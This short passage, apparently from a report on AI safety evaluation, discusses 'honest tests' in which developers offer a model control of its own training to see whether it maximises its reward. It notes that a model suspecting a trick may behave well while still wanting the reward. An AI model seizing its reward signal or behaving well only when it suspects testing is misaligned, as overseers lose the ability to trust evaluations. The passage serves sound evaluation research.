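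The signal-seeking test is the hardest to interpret, because an agent may not believe the notice. Redwood Research raises the same problem for what it calls honest tests, in which developers truthfully offer a model control of its own training inside an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that suspects a trick may behave well even if it wants the reward, so a negative result would be weak evidence against signal-seeking.
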